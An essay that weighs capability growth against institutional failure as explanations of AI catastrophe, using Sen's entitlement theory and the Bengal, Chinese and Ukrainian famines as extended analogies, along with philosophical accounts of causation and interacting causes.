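# Capability Growth and Institutional Failure as Explanations of AI Catastrophe

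## Two explanations of catastrophe, and why famine is the comparison

A famine is an episode of mass death caused by mass starvation. The obvious explanation is a shortage of food, and in 1981 the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) usually judged the danger by the food available per head. The same year, economist Amartya Sen's *Poverty and Famines* argued that people starve when they lose the means to get food, which can happen whether or not the total food supply has fallen. Sen (2013) recalled in *Why is there so much hunger in the world?*, a lecture to the FAO, that its director-general when the book came out had called it absolutely the worst book on food and famine he had ever read.

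Sen argued that a country can hold enough food for everybody while millions of its people starve. A high figure for food per head may even do harm, because it can give officials what he called "a false sense of security" and lead them not to act.

Discussion of artificial intelligence also often starts from an overall figure: how able the best AI systems are, and how fast that ability is growing. If food per head was a poor guide to famine, this figure might be an equally poor guide to AI disaster, but it could also be the right one to watch.

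Sen thought food output mattered, and he warned in the lecture against swapping one mistake for its opposite. A note on the website Economics and Poverty describes the lasting contribution of the 1981 book modestly, as the idea that famines can have several causes, including a fall in total food. The comparison with famine therefore doesn't show that AI capability is unimportant. At most, it could suggest that looking at capability alone is a mistake.

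The *capability-growth explanation* is the view that the risk of AI catastrophe rises mainly because AI systems become more capable. On this view, making the systems much more capable would increase the danger steeply if companies, laws and governments stayed the same. Improving those institutions without changing the systems would reduce the danger only a little.

The *institutional explanation* is the view that the risk depends mainly on how organisations, markets and states build, deploy and answer for AI. On this view, whether systems of a given ability lead to catastrophe depends on who runs them, under what rules, and what happens to those people when they make mistakes.

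The *access explanation* is closely related to the institutional view and is the closest to Sen's thinking. In this explanation, the danger is that people lose their claim on income, services and political power while total output grows.

Almost everyone accepts that capability growth and institutional failure both matter somewhat. The two main claims differ over which one mainly explains AI catastrophe, and it is harder than it looks to say what it would mean for one to matter more.

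### The terms

*Capability* means what an AI system can do, such as writing software or designing a molecule. (Sen's "capability approach", a theory of what people are free to do and be, is a different matter that happens to use the same word.)

An *aggregate variable* is a total or average for a whole system that ignores who has what. Food per head is one, and the ability of the best AI models serves as another, although it is a maximum rather than an average. Food per head does not show who holds the grain, and a test score does not show who controls the model or who could make those people stop.

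An *institution* is a lasting set of rules and organisations that shapes conduct, such as a court, a market, a regulator or a press. The term is broader than "government". It is also neutral, since a secret police force is an institution and may run very smoothly. In this argument, sound institutions differ from failed ones largely in their *accountability*, meaning that those who decide must answer to those affected and face consequences for failing them. A minister who explains a disaster to parliament but keeps the job has met only the first requirement.

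A *threat model* is a step-by-step account of how a harm could happen and the conditions it requires. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets out several in a standard form. One begins with a hazard (an AI model with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) capabilities), moves to an event (someone releases a CBRN agent) and ends in a consequence (mass injury and death). Chin prefers the term "risk pathway modeling" because "threat" implies an attacker, and some AI risks have no clear attacker. The objection is fair, but this debate uses "threat model" in a broad sense that includes harms without an attacker.

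Where it applies, Chin labels the model's capability the "hazard" and the other conditions further "risk sources". Chin concedes that this choice is somewhat subjective, and notes that it fits the capability tests that AI companies already run. Someone who favors institutional explanations could give the "hazard" label to the missing check on who gets to use the model, without changing any step in the pathway.

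*Catastrophe* means either harm on the scale of a million or more deaths, or a permanent loss of human control over the future. These outcomes are very different, so an argument about one may not apply to the other. Chin's definition of catastrophic risk is close to the first, with "several million fatalities" as an example, but it also includes severe disruption of the global political order.

Famine researchers also set thresholds by number of deaths. In *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (2025), de Waal, Hatton and Krifcher explain that their main catalogue of famines since 1870 includes only those that killed 100,000 people or more, chiefly because a lower threshold would make the work unmanageable. They use the scale from Howe and Devereux's *Famine intensity and magnitude scales* (2004), in which the top category, "catastrophic famine", starts at a million deaths. This happens to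 match the death toll in the AI definition.

A death toll is an aggregate variable, so it doesn't show what share of a population died. The starvation of the Herero and Nama in German South West Africa in 1904 killed an estimated 40,000 to 80,000 people, most of their population, but falls below the 100,000-death threshold.

### What a "driver" can be

People on both sides say their favoured factor "drives" the risk. The word has at least three meanings, and a factor can drive the risk in one sense but not the others.

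"Driver" can mean a necessary condition, something without which the disaster would not happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) gives the philosopher J. L. Mackie's example of a house that burns to the ground. A short circuit, oxygen and the lack of a sprinkler system, with some other conditions, are together enough to burn it down. So is a different set that includes an arsonist, petrol and oxygen. Oxygen is in both sets, but a fire investigator would not name it as the cause. AI capability is a driver in at least this sense, because a system that can do nothing cannot kill a million people. However, being necessary does little to show that capability growth explains a catastrophe.

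A house fire can start without a short circuit, as in arson. When a short circuit does contribute to a fire, it is a necessary part of one set of conditions that is enough to start it, though other sets would also be enough. Institutional failure might play the same role in AI catastrophe, essential to some routes and absent from others.

"Driver" can also mean the factor that differs between disaster and safety. If one house burned and the house next door did not, and only the first had faulty wiring, we blame the wiring rather than the oxygen that both houses had. Mackie calls the circumstances that an inquirer holds fixed, and so does not count as causes, the "causal field". The choice of field can change what counts as a cause. If the field includes the fact that a person was born and lived for a while, then being born is not a cause of that person's death. If the field leaves that fact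 out, being born can be counted as a cause with enough ingenuity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

Much of the disagreement about AI could come from people making different comparisons. Someone who compares this year with five years ago sees that AI systems have changed enormously and institutions less so, and concludes that capability is the difference. If they instead compared two companies using much the same models in the same year, capability would be fixed, and they would find the difference in how people run the companies. Each conclusion could be right for the comparison that produced it.

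"Driver" can also mean the factor most open to change. Some philosophers base their theory of causation on a similar idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, the basic idea is that if one thing causes another, changing the first in the right way should change the second. R. G. Collingwood, an early member of this school, went further and argued that the cause, for a given person, is whichever condition that person can produce or prevent. A legislator can write a liability law but cannot easily make a model less capable, while an engineer who decides what to train may be in the opposite position. On Collingwood's view, the two could name different causes of the same disaster without contradicting each other.

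The factor that accounts for most of the differences is not necessarily the best one to change. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 article on genetics, gives the standard example. Even if genetic differences account for all the variation in a trait within a population (a heritability of 1.0), a simple change in the environment could still alter the trait completely.

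### Two causes that interact

Suppose that somebody could score the harm from AI under four sets of conditions. The scores below are invented.

| | Sound institutions | Failed institutions |
|---|---|---|
| **Low capability** | 1 | 5 |
| **High capability** | 5 | 100 |

Moving from low to high capability adds 4 to the harm when institutions are sound (from 1 to 5) and 95 when they have failed (from 5 to 100). The table is symmetrical, so institutional failure also adds 4 when capability is low and 95 when it is high.

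Neither capability nor institutional failure accounts for a fixed share of the 100, because the amount each adds depends on which comes first. If capability rises from the safest case and institutions then fail, capability adds 4 and institutional failure adds 95. If institutions fail first, they add 4 and capability adds 95. Of the total rise of 99, each cause produces 4 by itself, and the remaining 91 appears only when both are present.

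Lewontin illustrates the general point with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, it is fair to measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. The AI table would resemble the first case if the last score were 9 instead of 100. Each cause would then add 4 whether or not the other was present, and "half each" would be a sensible answer.

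Averaging each cause's contribution over the two orders in which the causes can be added gives each one 49.5 of the 99-point rise. But the same method also gives equal halves in the table that ends in 9, so it doesn't show why the harm is 100, which is what most needs explaining.

When capability is high and institutions have failed, repairing the institutions reduces the harm from 100 to 5, and so does reducing capability. Each remedy alone removes 95, so the two reductions add up to 190, far more than the total harm. Showing that one remedy would prevent 95 per cent of the harm therefore doesn't show that the other factor is minor. The choice between remedies depends on what each would cost and whether anyone can carry it out.

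A researcher's findings also depend on which cases are on record. Harm would vary from 5 to 100 because of institutions if every case involved highly capable systems, but because of capability if institutions had failed in every case. Lewontin calls such an analysis "local" because it describes the cases in the sample and may not describe how the causes work in general. This would be a problem for AI if the record contained only low-capability cases, since researchers would see institutional failure adding 4 to the harm and have no evidence that it adds 95 when capability is high.

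The word "mainly" still has a meaning here. If the score for high capability with sound institutions were 95 instead of 5, capability would add 94 or 95 whatever the institutions were like, and institutional failure would add only 4 or 5. The capability-growth explanation would then be correct. If that score stayed at 5 and the score for low capability with failed institutions were raised to 95, the institutional explanation would be correct. So much of the disagreement depends on two factual questions: how much harm very capable systems would do under sound institutions, and how much harm weaker systems would do under failed ones.

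### Why famine

Famine researchers have faced the same problem. De Waal and colleagues sort the causes of each famine into immediate ones (the trigger), contributory ones (whatever let a preventable famine develop) and structural ones (lasting sources of vulnerability). They say that these labels do not represent how the three layers relate. Readers can use their catalogue to count the famines in which a given factor appears, but not to measure how much that factor contributed.

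Still, unlike the study of AI catastrophe, the study of famine has a trusted aggregate variable that came under sustained criticism, rival explanations that scholars have debated for decades, and a record of disasters going back a century and a half. AI has produced no catastrophe in either sense, so people who argue about the causes of one have to reason from smaller harms, theory, or other kinds of disaster.

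The famine scholars wrote about grain, wages, prices, wars and governments, so each step from their findings to AI is an inference by analogy that may be wrong. Historians of disaster face a milder version of this difficulty. *Classifications and Concepts*, a chapter from a book in that field, asks whether it makes sense to compare epidemics with earthquakes, or tsunamis with sand drifts, and concludes that overall it does, though the practical measures differ from one hazard to another. That is a reason to try the comparison with AI, but it doesn't guarantee that the comparison will work. An obvious reason for doubt is that more food ordinarily protects people, while more capability is what one side of this argument fears.

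## How people starve while food is available

Sen's *Poverty and Famines* (1981) starts from ownership, because food protects only the people who can get it. Someone might own a loaf of bread because they bought it with money from selling a bamboo umbrella. They could make the umbrella because bamboo grew on land they inherited from their father. If any of these steps had failed, they could not have bought the bread, even though the shop had it.

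### From possessions to food

Sen uses *entitlement* to mean what a person can lawfully get, whether or not they deserve it. In a market economy with private property, people's main entitlements are what they get by trading with a willing partner, what they produce with resources they own or hire, their own labour and what it earns, and what an owner freely gives or leaves them. State benefits also count. Sen thought rich countries avoided famine because of social security rather than high average incomes. He thought that without social security, the unemployment in Britain and America at the time would have caused widespread starvation.

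*The Entitlement Approach to Famine* (Osmani, 1993) defines a person's *endowment* as everything they legally own, including land, animals, skills and the ability to work. Their *entitlement set* is every combination of goods and services they could lawfully obtain with that endowment. The *exchange entitlement mapping*, or E-mapping, connects the two. It covers how much rice a field yields, what a day's work pays, what rice costs and what the state gives to people without work.

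In symbols, let x be the endowment, E(x) the entitlement set, and F the set of all combinations that include enough food to live on. Unless charity or theft intervenes, the person starves when no combination belongs to both sets:

E(x) ∩ F = ∅

If the person only buys and sells at fixed prices p, then E(x) contains every combination y that costs no more than the endowment x would sell for, that is, p·y ≤ p·x.

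People can starve because x shrinks, as when drought kills a herder's cattle. They can also starve while x stays the same, because the mapping E has changed. For example, a labourer may be as strong as last year but get far less rice for a day's work.

For people who live by selling one thing, Sen reduces all this to a simple formula:

food a person can get = amount sold × (price of what they sell ÷ price of food)

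For farmers who eat the rice they grow, the price ratio is 1, so only the harvest matters. If it fails, they suffer what Sen calls a *direct entitlement failure*. People who must sell goods or labour to buy food can suffer a *trade entitlement failure*, either because the price ratio falls or because they can't sell as much, for instance when nobody is hiring. Losing a wage to a machine would also be a trade entitlement failure. Ethiopian herders can suffer both failures at once, because they eat some of what their animals produce and sell animals to buy grain.

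Suppose a labourer earns 100 coins a day and rice costs 25 coins a kilogram. The daily wage buys 4 kg, and the family needs 2 kg a day. Then the wage rises to 150 coins while the price of rice quadruples to 100. The wage now buys only 1.5 kg, and the family starves even though the harvest is as large as before and the labourer still has a job. To buy the 2 kg the family needs, the wage would have had to double to 200 coins.

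A sharecropper next door may also own nothing except the ability to work. But sharecroppers receive part of the crop for their work, so this one can eat the rice directly and its price hardly matters. Sen distrusts "the poor" as a category for explaining famine because two equally poor families can face quite different dangers.

If the harvest hasn't changed, either other people are eating the rice that the labourer's family no longer eats, merchants have sent it elsewhere, or somebody is storing it. Much of the dispute over the Bengal famine is about where that rice was and whether it existed at all.

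### Bengal in 1943

Japan's conquest of Burma in early 1942 ended Bengal's imports of Burmese rice. In October a cyclone struck the province, followed by torrential rain and a fungal disease. The winter crop, which normally supplied nearly three-quarters of Bengal's rice, was 83 per cent of the previous four years' average. The official Famine Inquiry Commission put the deaths at about 1.5 million, but Sen calculated that the commission's method gives around three million. *Demographic crisis*, an article in History Ireland by the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda, estimates over two million. All three estimates exceed the million-death threshold for a catastrophe.

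The commission blamed a serious shortage of rice. Sen tested this explanation, which he called "food availability decline", against the commission's own data. For each year he added up the previous winter's crop, that year's spring and autumn crops, and net imports. The total for 1943 was about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years, but 13 per cent above the total for 1941, when there was no famine. He then added wheat, allowed for population growth, and took out the unusually large imports that arrived late in 1943. Supply per head in 1943 was still nearly 7 per cent higher than in 1941.

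Sen's first two percentages imply that 1941 was itself a lean year, about 16 per cent below the same average. If Bengal came through 1941 without famine, a shortage of that size can't be enough to cause one. But people may have survived 1941 by eating old stocks, which would weaken the comparison, and nobody recorded how much rice they carried over. Sen looked instead at averages over two and three years, and found no sign of stocks running down before the famine.

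The price of rice changed far more than the estimated supply. In Calcutta, a maund of rice (about 37 kg) cost 13 to 14 rupees wholesale in December 1942, 21 in March 1943 and 37 in August. Compared with 1939–40, farm wages were 25 per cent higher in 1942–43, while food grain cost nearly four times as much in 1943. A day's work therefore bought about a third as much grain as before, which is close to the invented example.

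Sen also found wage records in the log books of a farm and a dairy in Birbhum district. Between December 1941 and May 1943, the daily wage there rose by 35 per cent while the price of rice rose more than fivefold, so a day's wage bought only 24 per cent as much rice as before.

If Sen was right, the famine should have hit people who bought rice much harder than people who grew it. The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis and colleagues surveyed a fifth of the families in 386 villages, and Sen used their data to work out how many families in each occupation became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944.

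| Occupation | Families who became destitute |
|---|---|
| Fishing | 9.6% |
| Transport | 6.0% |
| Agricultural labour | 4.6% |
| Craft | 3.8% |
| Trade | 2.2% |
| Peasant farming and sharecropping | 1.3% |

These are rates of destitution, and Sen had much less evidence on deaths by occupation. His best evidence came from a survey of five villages in Faridpur district, which classed 40 per cent of agricultural labourers' families as "wiped off" during 1943, compared with 6 per cent of peasants' and sharecroppers' families. The sample is small, but the pattern matches the larger survey.

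Sen called Bengal a "boom famine". The government was financing enormous military construction, largely by printing money, and people with war-related incomes could pay more for food. Officials also secured food for Calcutta through schemes for its industrial and public employees, which covered more than a million workers and their dependants. Rural labourers mostly shared in neither the boom nor this protection, and their wages reflected decades of fairly stable prices.

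Storing rice became a good investment once prices were rising quickly. The price had roughly doubled during 1942, while borrowing cost about 7 per cent a year. Sen argued that farmers and traders held back so much of the winter harvest that a moderate shortfall in production became an exceptional shortfall in the market. Bans on moving grain between provinces kept cheaper rice out. Hungry villagers also stopped paying for things they could do without, which ruined the people who provided them. By the summer of 1943, a barber in Bolpur could get less than a fifth as much rice for a haircut as in December 1941.

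### How much rice there was

Sen's supply figures are the weakest part of his case. Ó Gráda (2010), in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’*, points out that Bengal had little food to spare even in a normal year. A normal crop of about nine million tons gave each person roughly a pound of rice a day, or less than 2,000 calories for an adult man. In February 1943 Bengal's agriculture minister estimated the year's output at 6.9 million tons, against a need of 9.3 million. A leading rice merchant later put the shortage at only one million tons, after allowing for old stocks and the autumn crop. Ó Gráda doesn't think anyone can determine the size of the shortfall, but he concludes that it was real.

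In June 1943 the Bengal government sent local committees and thirty thousand temporary workers to search the countryside for hoarded rice. In August, 2,850 officers spent two days inspecting shops and homes in Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah. In September the government admitted in a confidential memorandum that the searches had found about 300,000 tons in the districts, almost none of it surplus, and practically nothing in Calcutta that counted as a hoard. Of 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering in July, only 43 concerned rice, while 115 concerned sugar.

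Prices also suggest that merchants were not holding large stocks. If they had been, they would have rushed to sell after the good harvest of late 1943, and the price should have collapsed. Instead, rice in early 1944 cost about as much in real terms as it had two years earlier.

Ó Gráda also cites the wave of forced land sales in 1943 as a sign of a poor harvest. This is weaker evidence, because smallholders who had to buy part of their rice would have sold land to pay for it whether scarcity or inflation had raised the price. The distress of the middle peasants is stronger evidence, because they grew rice and should have profited from high prices if they had any rice to spare.

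Yet one of his own results supports Sen. Across 24 districts, how far farm output fell did not help explain the rise in deaths. The harvest failed worst in the west, but nearly two-thirds of the extra deaths were in the east, in districts that normally brought in rice from elsewhere. Traders did not move enough rice across the province, and in the second half of 1943 the black-market price rose much higher in the east. Twenty-four districts with poor records make a weak test, but the result suggests that even if the shortage was real, it did not decide who died.

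The agricultural economist Peter Bowbrick has attacked Sen's account since 1986. Bowbrick (2020), in *Toxic famine research and how it suppresses its critics*, even alleges fraud, but some of his objections are serious. He argues that the crop statistics are far too unreliable for Sen's comparison of 1943 with 1941. He also calculates that if redistribution alone caused the famine, some groups must have eaten two to six times as much as usual, which he thinks impossible. This is a fair challenge to anyone who says there was plenty of rice, especially since the searches found so little. But if the crop figures can be off by more than 50 per cent, as Bowbrick says, they can't establish the roughly 40 per cent crop failure he describes either.

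Bowbrick also makes the more general charge that Sen's theory causes deaths by leading people to misread shortages and refuse food imports. Osmani answers that the theory doesn't require anyone to deny a shortage. In the theory, a failed crop starves farmers by destroying the food they grow to eat, which is called direct entitlement failure, and starves labourers by raising prices or destroying jobs. Osmani also rejects the idea that a famine caused by redistribution can be cured only by reversing the redistribution, which he compares to helping earthquake victims by undoing the earthquake. Bringing in food may be much easier. Sen had already written in 1981 that breaking a famine takes a large public supply of food, whatever caused the famine.

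This defence works, but it makes the theory impossible to refute. On Osmani's reading, "entitlement failure" is what famine means, so no famine could show the theory to be wrong. Researchers can use the theory to decide where to look, but evidence can still overturn what they conclude about a particular famine. Osmani himself thinks that the economic historian Omkar Goswami, who reconstructed the supply data for Bengal, comes close to making a convincing case against Sen's view of the famine there.

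The Bengal famine most likely had both causes. Food supply fell in a province with almost none to spare, and the purchasing power of labourers, fishermen and craftsmen collapsed, which largely determined who went without. Sen's evidence on wages and occupations holds even if his supply figures are wrong.

### The diagnosis that kept food away

British officials also blamed distribution. For the first half of 1943, the viceroy in Delhi, Lord Linlithgow, and the Secretary of State for India in London, Leo Amery, insisted that India had enough grain and that the trouble was "grave maldistribution". They blamed everybody from the farmer upwards for holding grain back. H. S. Suhrawardy, who became Bengal's minister for food supplies that spring, promoted the same doctrine of "sufficiency". In July he told a conference in Delhi that Bengal was suffering a very great famine. Delegates from other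 provinces applauded the suggestion that hoarding was the only reason people were starving.

Suhrawardy later explained his earlier optimism by saying that insisting on a shortage would only have caused panic and more hoarding. The fear had some basis, because the price of rice had jumped after the agriculture minister published his gloomy estimate in February. But under the policy, officials searched houses while Bengal needed grain.

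Linlithgow changed his mind by mid-July and demanded imports urgently. When Amery put the case to the war cabinet in London on 31 July, ministers replied that hoarding, rather than a physical lack of grain, had caused the problem and that imports would not solve it. They offered 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley and no more than 50,000 tons of Australian wheat, which was to be held in Colombo pending instructions. On 24 September they decided they could not divert ships to carry grain to India before its next harvest.

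People can therefore die because officials wrongly blame distribution, as well as because they wrongly blame a shortage. In Bengal, this mistake delayed the requests for help by months and gave ministers a reason to refuse them. It is harder to say how many deaths it caused, because the talk of hoarding may have been partly an excuse. Ó Gráda thinks that those in authority knew there was a shortfall, and the war cabinet was still refusing in September, after Amery and the head of British forces in India had both pleaded for food. He calls the famine "the product of wartime priorities" and believes that Bengal could have managed the same shortfall in peacetime.

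Sen, by contrast, thought these officials were roughly right about how much food there was and disastrously wrong about what causes famines. In January 1943 their estimates looked safe enough that Linlithgow pressed Bengal to send rice to Ceylon. The two readings are more compatible than they seem, because officials who trusted a reassuring total needed another explanation for the hunger, and greedy merchants were an easy one. Sen later explained the hunger by falling real wages. That diagnosis would have called for relief work and public food, but both needed grain. Bengal never invoked its Famine Code, which would have required the government to organise relief. The governor explained that the province did not have the food for the prescribed rations.

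If the analogy with AI holds here, blaming institutions is not necessarily cautious, because someone who wrongly attributes all the danger to who controls AI systems might reject a necessary limit on capability.

### Seizure, war and power

In *Sen's Entitlement Approach* (2001), the famine researcher Stephen Devereux agrees that Sen's framework covers famines caused by a fall in food supply. His main complaint is that it treats famine too much as an economic event that happens to individuals and too little as a political one. The framework deals well with people losing the ability to buy food under the existing rules, but badly with famines in which armed men break those rules.

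Sen had admitted part of this. His theory covers what people can lawfully obtain, so it leaves out looting, and he called it defective wherever looting is important. He thought most recent famines had happened in societies with law and order. In Bengal, people died in front of well-stocked food shops that the state protected, and nobody had violated their entitlements because they weren't entitled to the food inside.

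But a footnote in Sen's book describes a different kind of famine, in the Chinese province of Szechwan in 1925. Invading troops loaded every available pack animal with grain and left, and the soldiers who replaced them took the rest of the district's food reserves. Changes in wages or prices don't explain why those villagers starved. Devereux argues that such violence is typical of modern famines, many of which happen during wars, so a theory that sets it aside leaves out too much.

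He also discusses Sen's admission that the theory explains starvation better than death. In Bengal, starvation was worst in the late summer and autumn of 1943, but deaths peaked in December, as cholera, malaria and smallpox spread through a weakened population. These diseases could also infect people who had enough money for rice.

Power mattered even in Bengal, where a legal system was in place. Fearing a Japanese landing, officials removed rice from coastal districts and took or destroyed boats that could carry ten or more people. Many of these boats belonged to fishermen, who had the highest rate of destitution of any occupation in the table. Sen's framework can treat the loss of a boat as a fall in its owner's endowment, but it does much less to explain why an official could take the boat or whether anyone could hold him accountable for the result. Those questions are harder to avoid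 in Ukraine and China, where the state took the grain itself.

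## Famine under central planning, war and censorship

The Chinese famine of 1959–61 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, most of them in the villages that grew the food. By then the state had abolished private farmland and banned private trade in grain. Peasants ate in communal kitchens and could not move away. Every autumn officials collected grain from the communal depots for the cities, exports and reserves, and the villagers had to live on the rest.

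Most researchers blame China's Great Famine on a poor harvest in 1959 and the large amount of grain that the state took afterwards. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, agree that both contributed, but argue that they could not have caused the famine on their own. Production per head fell by about 15 per cent in 1959, yet after the state had taken its share, the countryside still had an average of 2,329 calories per person per day. That was more than the 1,871 calories that the economists estimate people needed for heavy labour and healthy child development, and almost three times the 804 needed to avoid high mortality.

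The 804-calorie figure is open to doubt because there is little evidence on how little food people can survive on, and the economists scaled it from an assumed 900 calories for a working-age man. But the average was also above the higher benchmark. An earlier, lower estimate of 1,820 calories per person across the whole country is still close to that benchmark.

If the Chinese countryside as a whole had enough food, some parts of it must have had far too little. During the famine, death rates were higher in provinces that produced more grain per head, although grain production and death rates were unrelated in normal years. This is the opposite of the pattern we would expect if people starved because they couldn't afford surplus food from other regions, as Sen argued of Bengal.

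### Rebuilding the harvest figures

This pattern could be the result of false data, because officials inflated their harvest figures during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign from 1958 to industrialise China rapidly. If they exaggerated most in the provinces where the most people were dying, those provinces would look productive when they weren't.

Meng and colleagues therefore estimated the harvests from information that officials had little reason or opportunity to falsify. Using data from the years before and after the campaign, they modelled how each province's grain output depended on temperature, rainfall, suitability for grain, land area and rural population. These factors explained 93 per cent of the variation in output. They then used the weather, land and population of the famine years to predict each province's harvest, and found that more productive provinces still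 had higher death rates.

The method can't detect damage that the campaign itself did to farming, for instance by moving farm workers into industry, so it would overstate the harvest wherever officials pursued the campaign most fiercely. The economists checked for this with several measures of political zeal, including the scale of earlier purges and the use of communal dining halls. Zeal was, if anything, lower in the more productive provinces, so this error should have weakened the pattern.

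Officials could also have hidden deaths, so Meng and colleagues used the 1990 census to count survivors by year of birth. A severe famine leaves few people born shortly before or during it, because young children die and starving women have fewer babies. Among 511 counties, those with good conditions for growing grain had unusually few survivors born in the famine years. This method misses the deaths of old people, but it doesn't rely on death or harvest figures from the time.

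### Why the better farmland starved

The state aimed to take all the grain that villagers did not need for food and seed, so it took a larger share from productive areas. It set each area's quota in advance from past harvests and did not lower it if the new harvest was poor. Officials often needed more than a year to verify a harvest, so a quota could be based on figures two or more years old.

The invented figures below simplify an example from the study. Two regions have equal populations, and the state plans to leave each person 150 kg of grain. Both harvests are then a quarter smaller than expected.

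| Grain per head (kg) | Richer region | Poorer region | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 | 200 | 300 |
| Quota | 250 | 50 | 150 |
| Actual harvest | 300 | 150 | 225 |
| Left after the quota | 50 | 100 | 75 |

If people need 70 kg to survive, the average of 75 kg is enough, but the richer region starves.

In symbols, let e be the expected harvest per head, b the amount that the state plans to leave, and s the fraction of the harvest lost. The actual harvest is (1 − s)e and the quota is e − b, so the amount left is:

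(1 − s)e − (e − b) = b − se

Regions with larger expected harvests have less left. With these numbers, any region with an expected harvest above 320 kg per person is left with less than 70 kg.

The state could have collected the same total for the cities without starving anyone by waiting for the actual harvest, then taking 225 kg from the richer region and 75 kg from the poorer one. Both regions would have kept 75 kg. In a normal year, when s is zero, the fixed quota leaves every region with 150 kg and does no harm. The deaths in this example require both the bad harvest and the rigid quota, much as most of the harm in the earlier table of AI scores required both high capability and failed institutions.

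Death rates between 1954 and 1964 fit this account, since they rose where harvests fell furthest below what the state would have expected. From this, Meng and colleagues calculate that the procurement system explains 32 to 43 per cent of the famine's deaths. They call the calculation crude, and it leaves more than half of the deaths to other causes. Their main sample of 19 provinces excludes Sichuan, where *Mao's Great Leap Forward Famine in Perspective* (Bell and de Waal, 2026) puts the toll at 10.3 million out of 36 million nationally. Meng and colleagues say that their sample covers about 87 per cent of famine deaths, which can't be right if so many people died in Sichuan.

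Bell and de Waal emphasize lying more. Local officials, afraid of punishment and hoping for promotion, competed to report wildly exaggerated harvests, and the state based its share of the grain on those reports. This fits with the fixed quotas, because false reports would have raised the expected harvest. But a government that adjusted its quotas after seeing the real harvest could have corrected the mistake.

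The quotas may also have been rigid partly because village leaders lied about the harvest. They sometimes under-reported it to keep grain back, and sometimes over-reported it to please their superiors. Setting quotas without regard to these reports gave them less reason to lie, but it also meant disregarding accurate reports. The central leadership was badly informed for other reasons too. A purge in 1957 had removed many statisticians, and Mao cut the meetings of the party's Standing Committee, which made nearly all procurement decisions, from twice a week to six times a year.

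In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, raised the possibility of famine with the other leaders. Many of them did not believe him, and that autumn the state took a larger share of the harvest than the year before. A warning system, including one for AI incidents or whistleblowers, is of little use if the people in charge can dismiss its warnings without facing consequences. The government began a systematic response only in the summer of 1960, after a large proportion of the victims had died. It ended the famine in 1961 by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside, which used up 30 million tons of reserves.

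### Ukraine, 1932–33

The Soviet famine of 1932–33 killed about seven million people, roughly 40 per cent of them in Ukraine. Many historians believe that Stalin's government used the famine as a weapon against Ukrainians. Others, including Davies and Wheatcroft, argue that the harvest failed and that Ukraine suffered more because it was a major farming region.

Soviet harvest figures were also inflated, so *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2021) estimates the harvests from formerly secret records. It divides the amount of grain the state collected by the share of the harvest that a confidential report said this grain made up. This method gives Ukrainian harvests of 23.2 million tons in 1930, 16.8 million in 1931 and 9.1 million in 1932.

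The state took 4.2 million tons of the 1932 harvest. That left rural Ukraine with about 0.5 kg of grain per person per day, compared with an estimated need of 0.778 kg. If the state had taken nothing, villagers would have had 1.01 kg. If Ukraine had fed its own cities but sent no grain elsewhere, everyone there could have had 0.79 kg, just above the estimated need. That estimate is generous because it allows for heavy labour. The other Soviet republics could have had about 1 kg per person from their own harvests.

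After the state had taken its share of the harvest, the average food supply in rural China still looked sufficient, but in rural Ukraine it was far too low, and only the total harvest looked sufficient. Harvest size still mattered in Ukraine, where the state took 7.7 million tons in 1930, much more than in 1932, but left enough behind because the harvest was two and a half times as large as in 1932.

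Markevich and colleagues then compared death rates across provinces in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus that had similar harvests per head and similar urban populations. Death rates were higher where a larger share of the population had been ethnically Ukrainian before the famine, and the size of the harvest made no clear difference. They estimated that a wholly Ukrainian province would have had 51 more deaths per 1,000 people than one with no Ukrainians.

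The pattern also held outside Ukraine. It did not hold for other ethnic minorities in the sample or in the tsarist famine of 1892. Death rates dropped sharply at the border between Ukraine and Russia, but the drop disappeared once the researchers accounted for the ethnic make-up of each district. The state also took a larger share of the harvest from places with more Ukrainians.

The working paper estimates that anti-Ukrainian bias in Soviet policy explains up to 92 per cent of famine deaths in Ukraine and 77 per cent across the three republics. About half of the effect came through grain procurement. The abstract of the published version by Markevich and colleagues gives neither percentage and concludes only that bias contributed to the high death rate.

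These percentages estimate how many fewer people would have died if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as everybody else. The comparison holds the harvest fixed, so it doesn't show how many would have died after a good harvest. Nobody recorded death rates by ethnic group, so the researchers inferred them from each region's ethnic make-up.

Nobody has found an order from Stalin to create a famine. In its 1928 economic plan, the government already intended to leave less grain in areas with more Ukrainians, but the planned difference was too small to cause deaths on this scale. But in January 1933, as starvation approached its peak, Moscow closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus to stop peasants from leaving. The closure is hard to explain if Moscow did not know about the famine.

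"Institutional failure" can therefore mean different things. China's procurement system failed partly because its leaders did not know, or refused to believe, how much grain there was. Soviet officials in Ukraine were better at carrying out their instructions, and more competent officials might have collected even more grain. In both countries, the starving had no way to hold the people who set the quotas accountable.

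### War, income and the fall in famine deaths

War has since replaced collective farming as the main trigger of famine. De Waal and Bell (2026), in *Natural Disasters and Man-made Famines*, sort famines since 1870 that killed at least 100,000 people by their immediate trigger. They count 36 triggered by armed conflict, 16 by weather or other natural causes, 11 by government policy and 5 by genocide. The World Peace Foundation, which maintains the data, attributes almost 90 per cent of starvation deaths between 1870 and 1980 to imperial conquest, great wars or totalitarian repression in *Is the Era of Great Famines Over?*

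*War Famines* (de Waal and Bell, 2026) reports that all recent great famines have involved war, genocide or both. The last country to suffer one without being at war was North Korea in the 1990s. But since 1950, only about one in ten ongoing wars has led to a great famine, directly or indirectly. The wars in Korea and Vietnam killed huge numbers of people in battle, but the data include no mass starvation in either.

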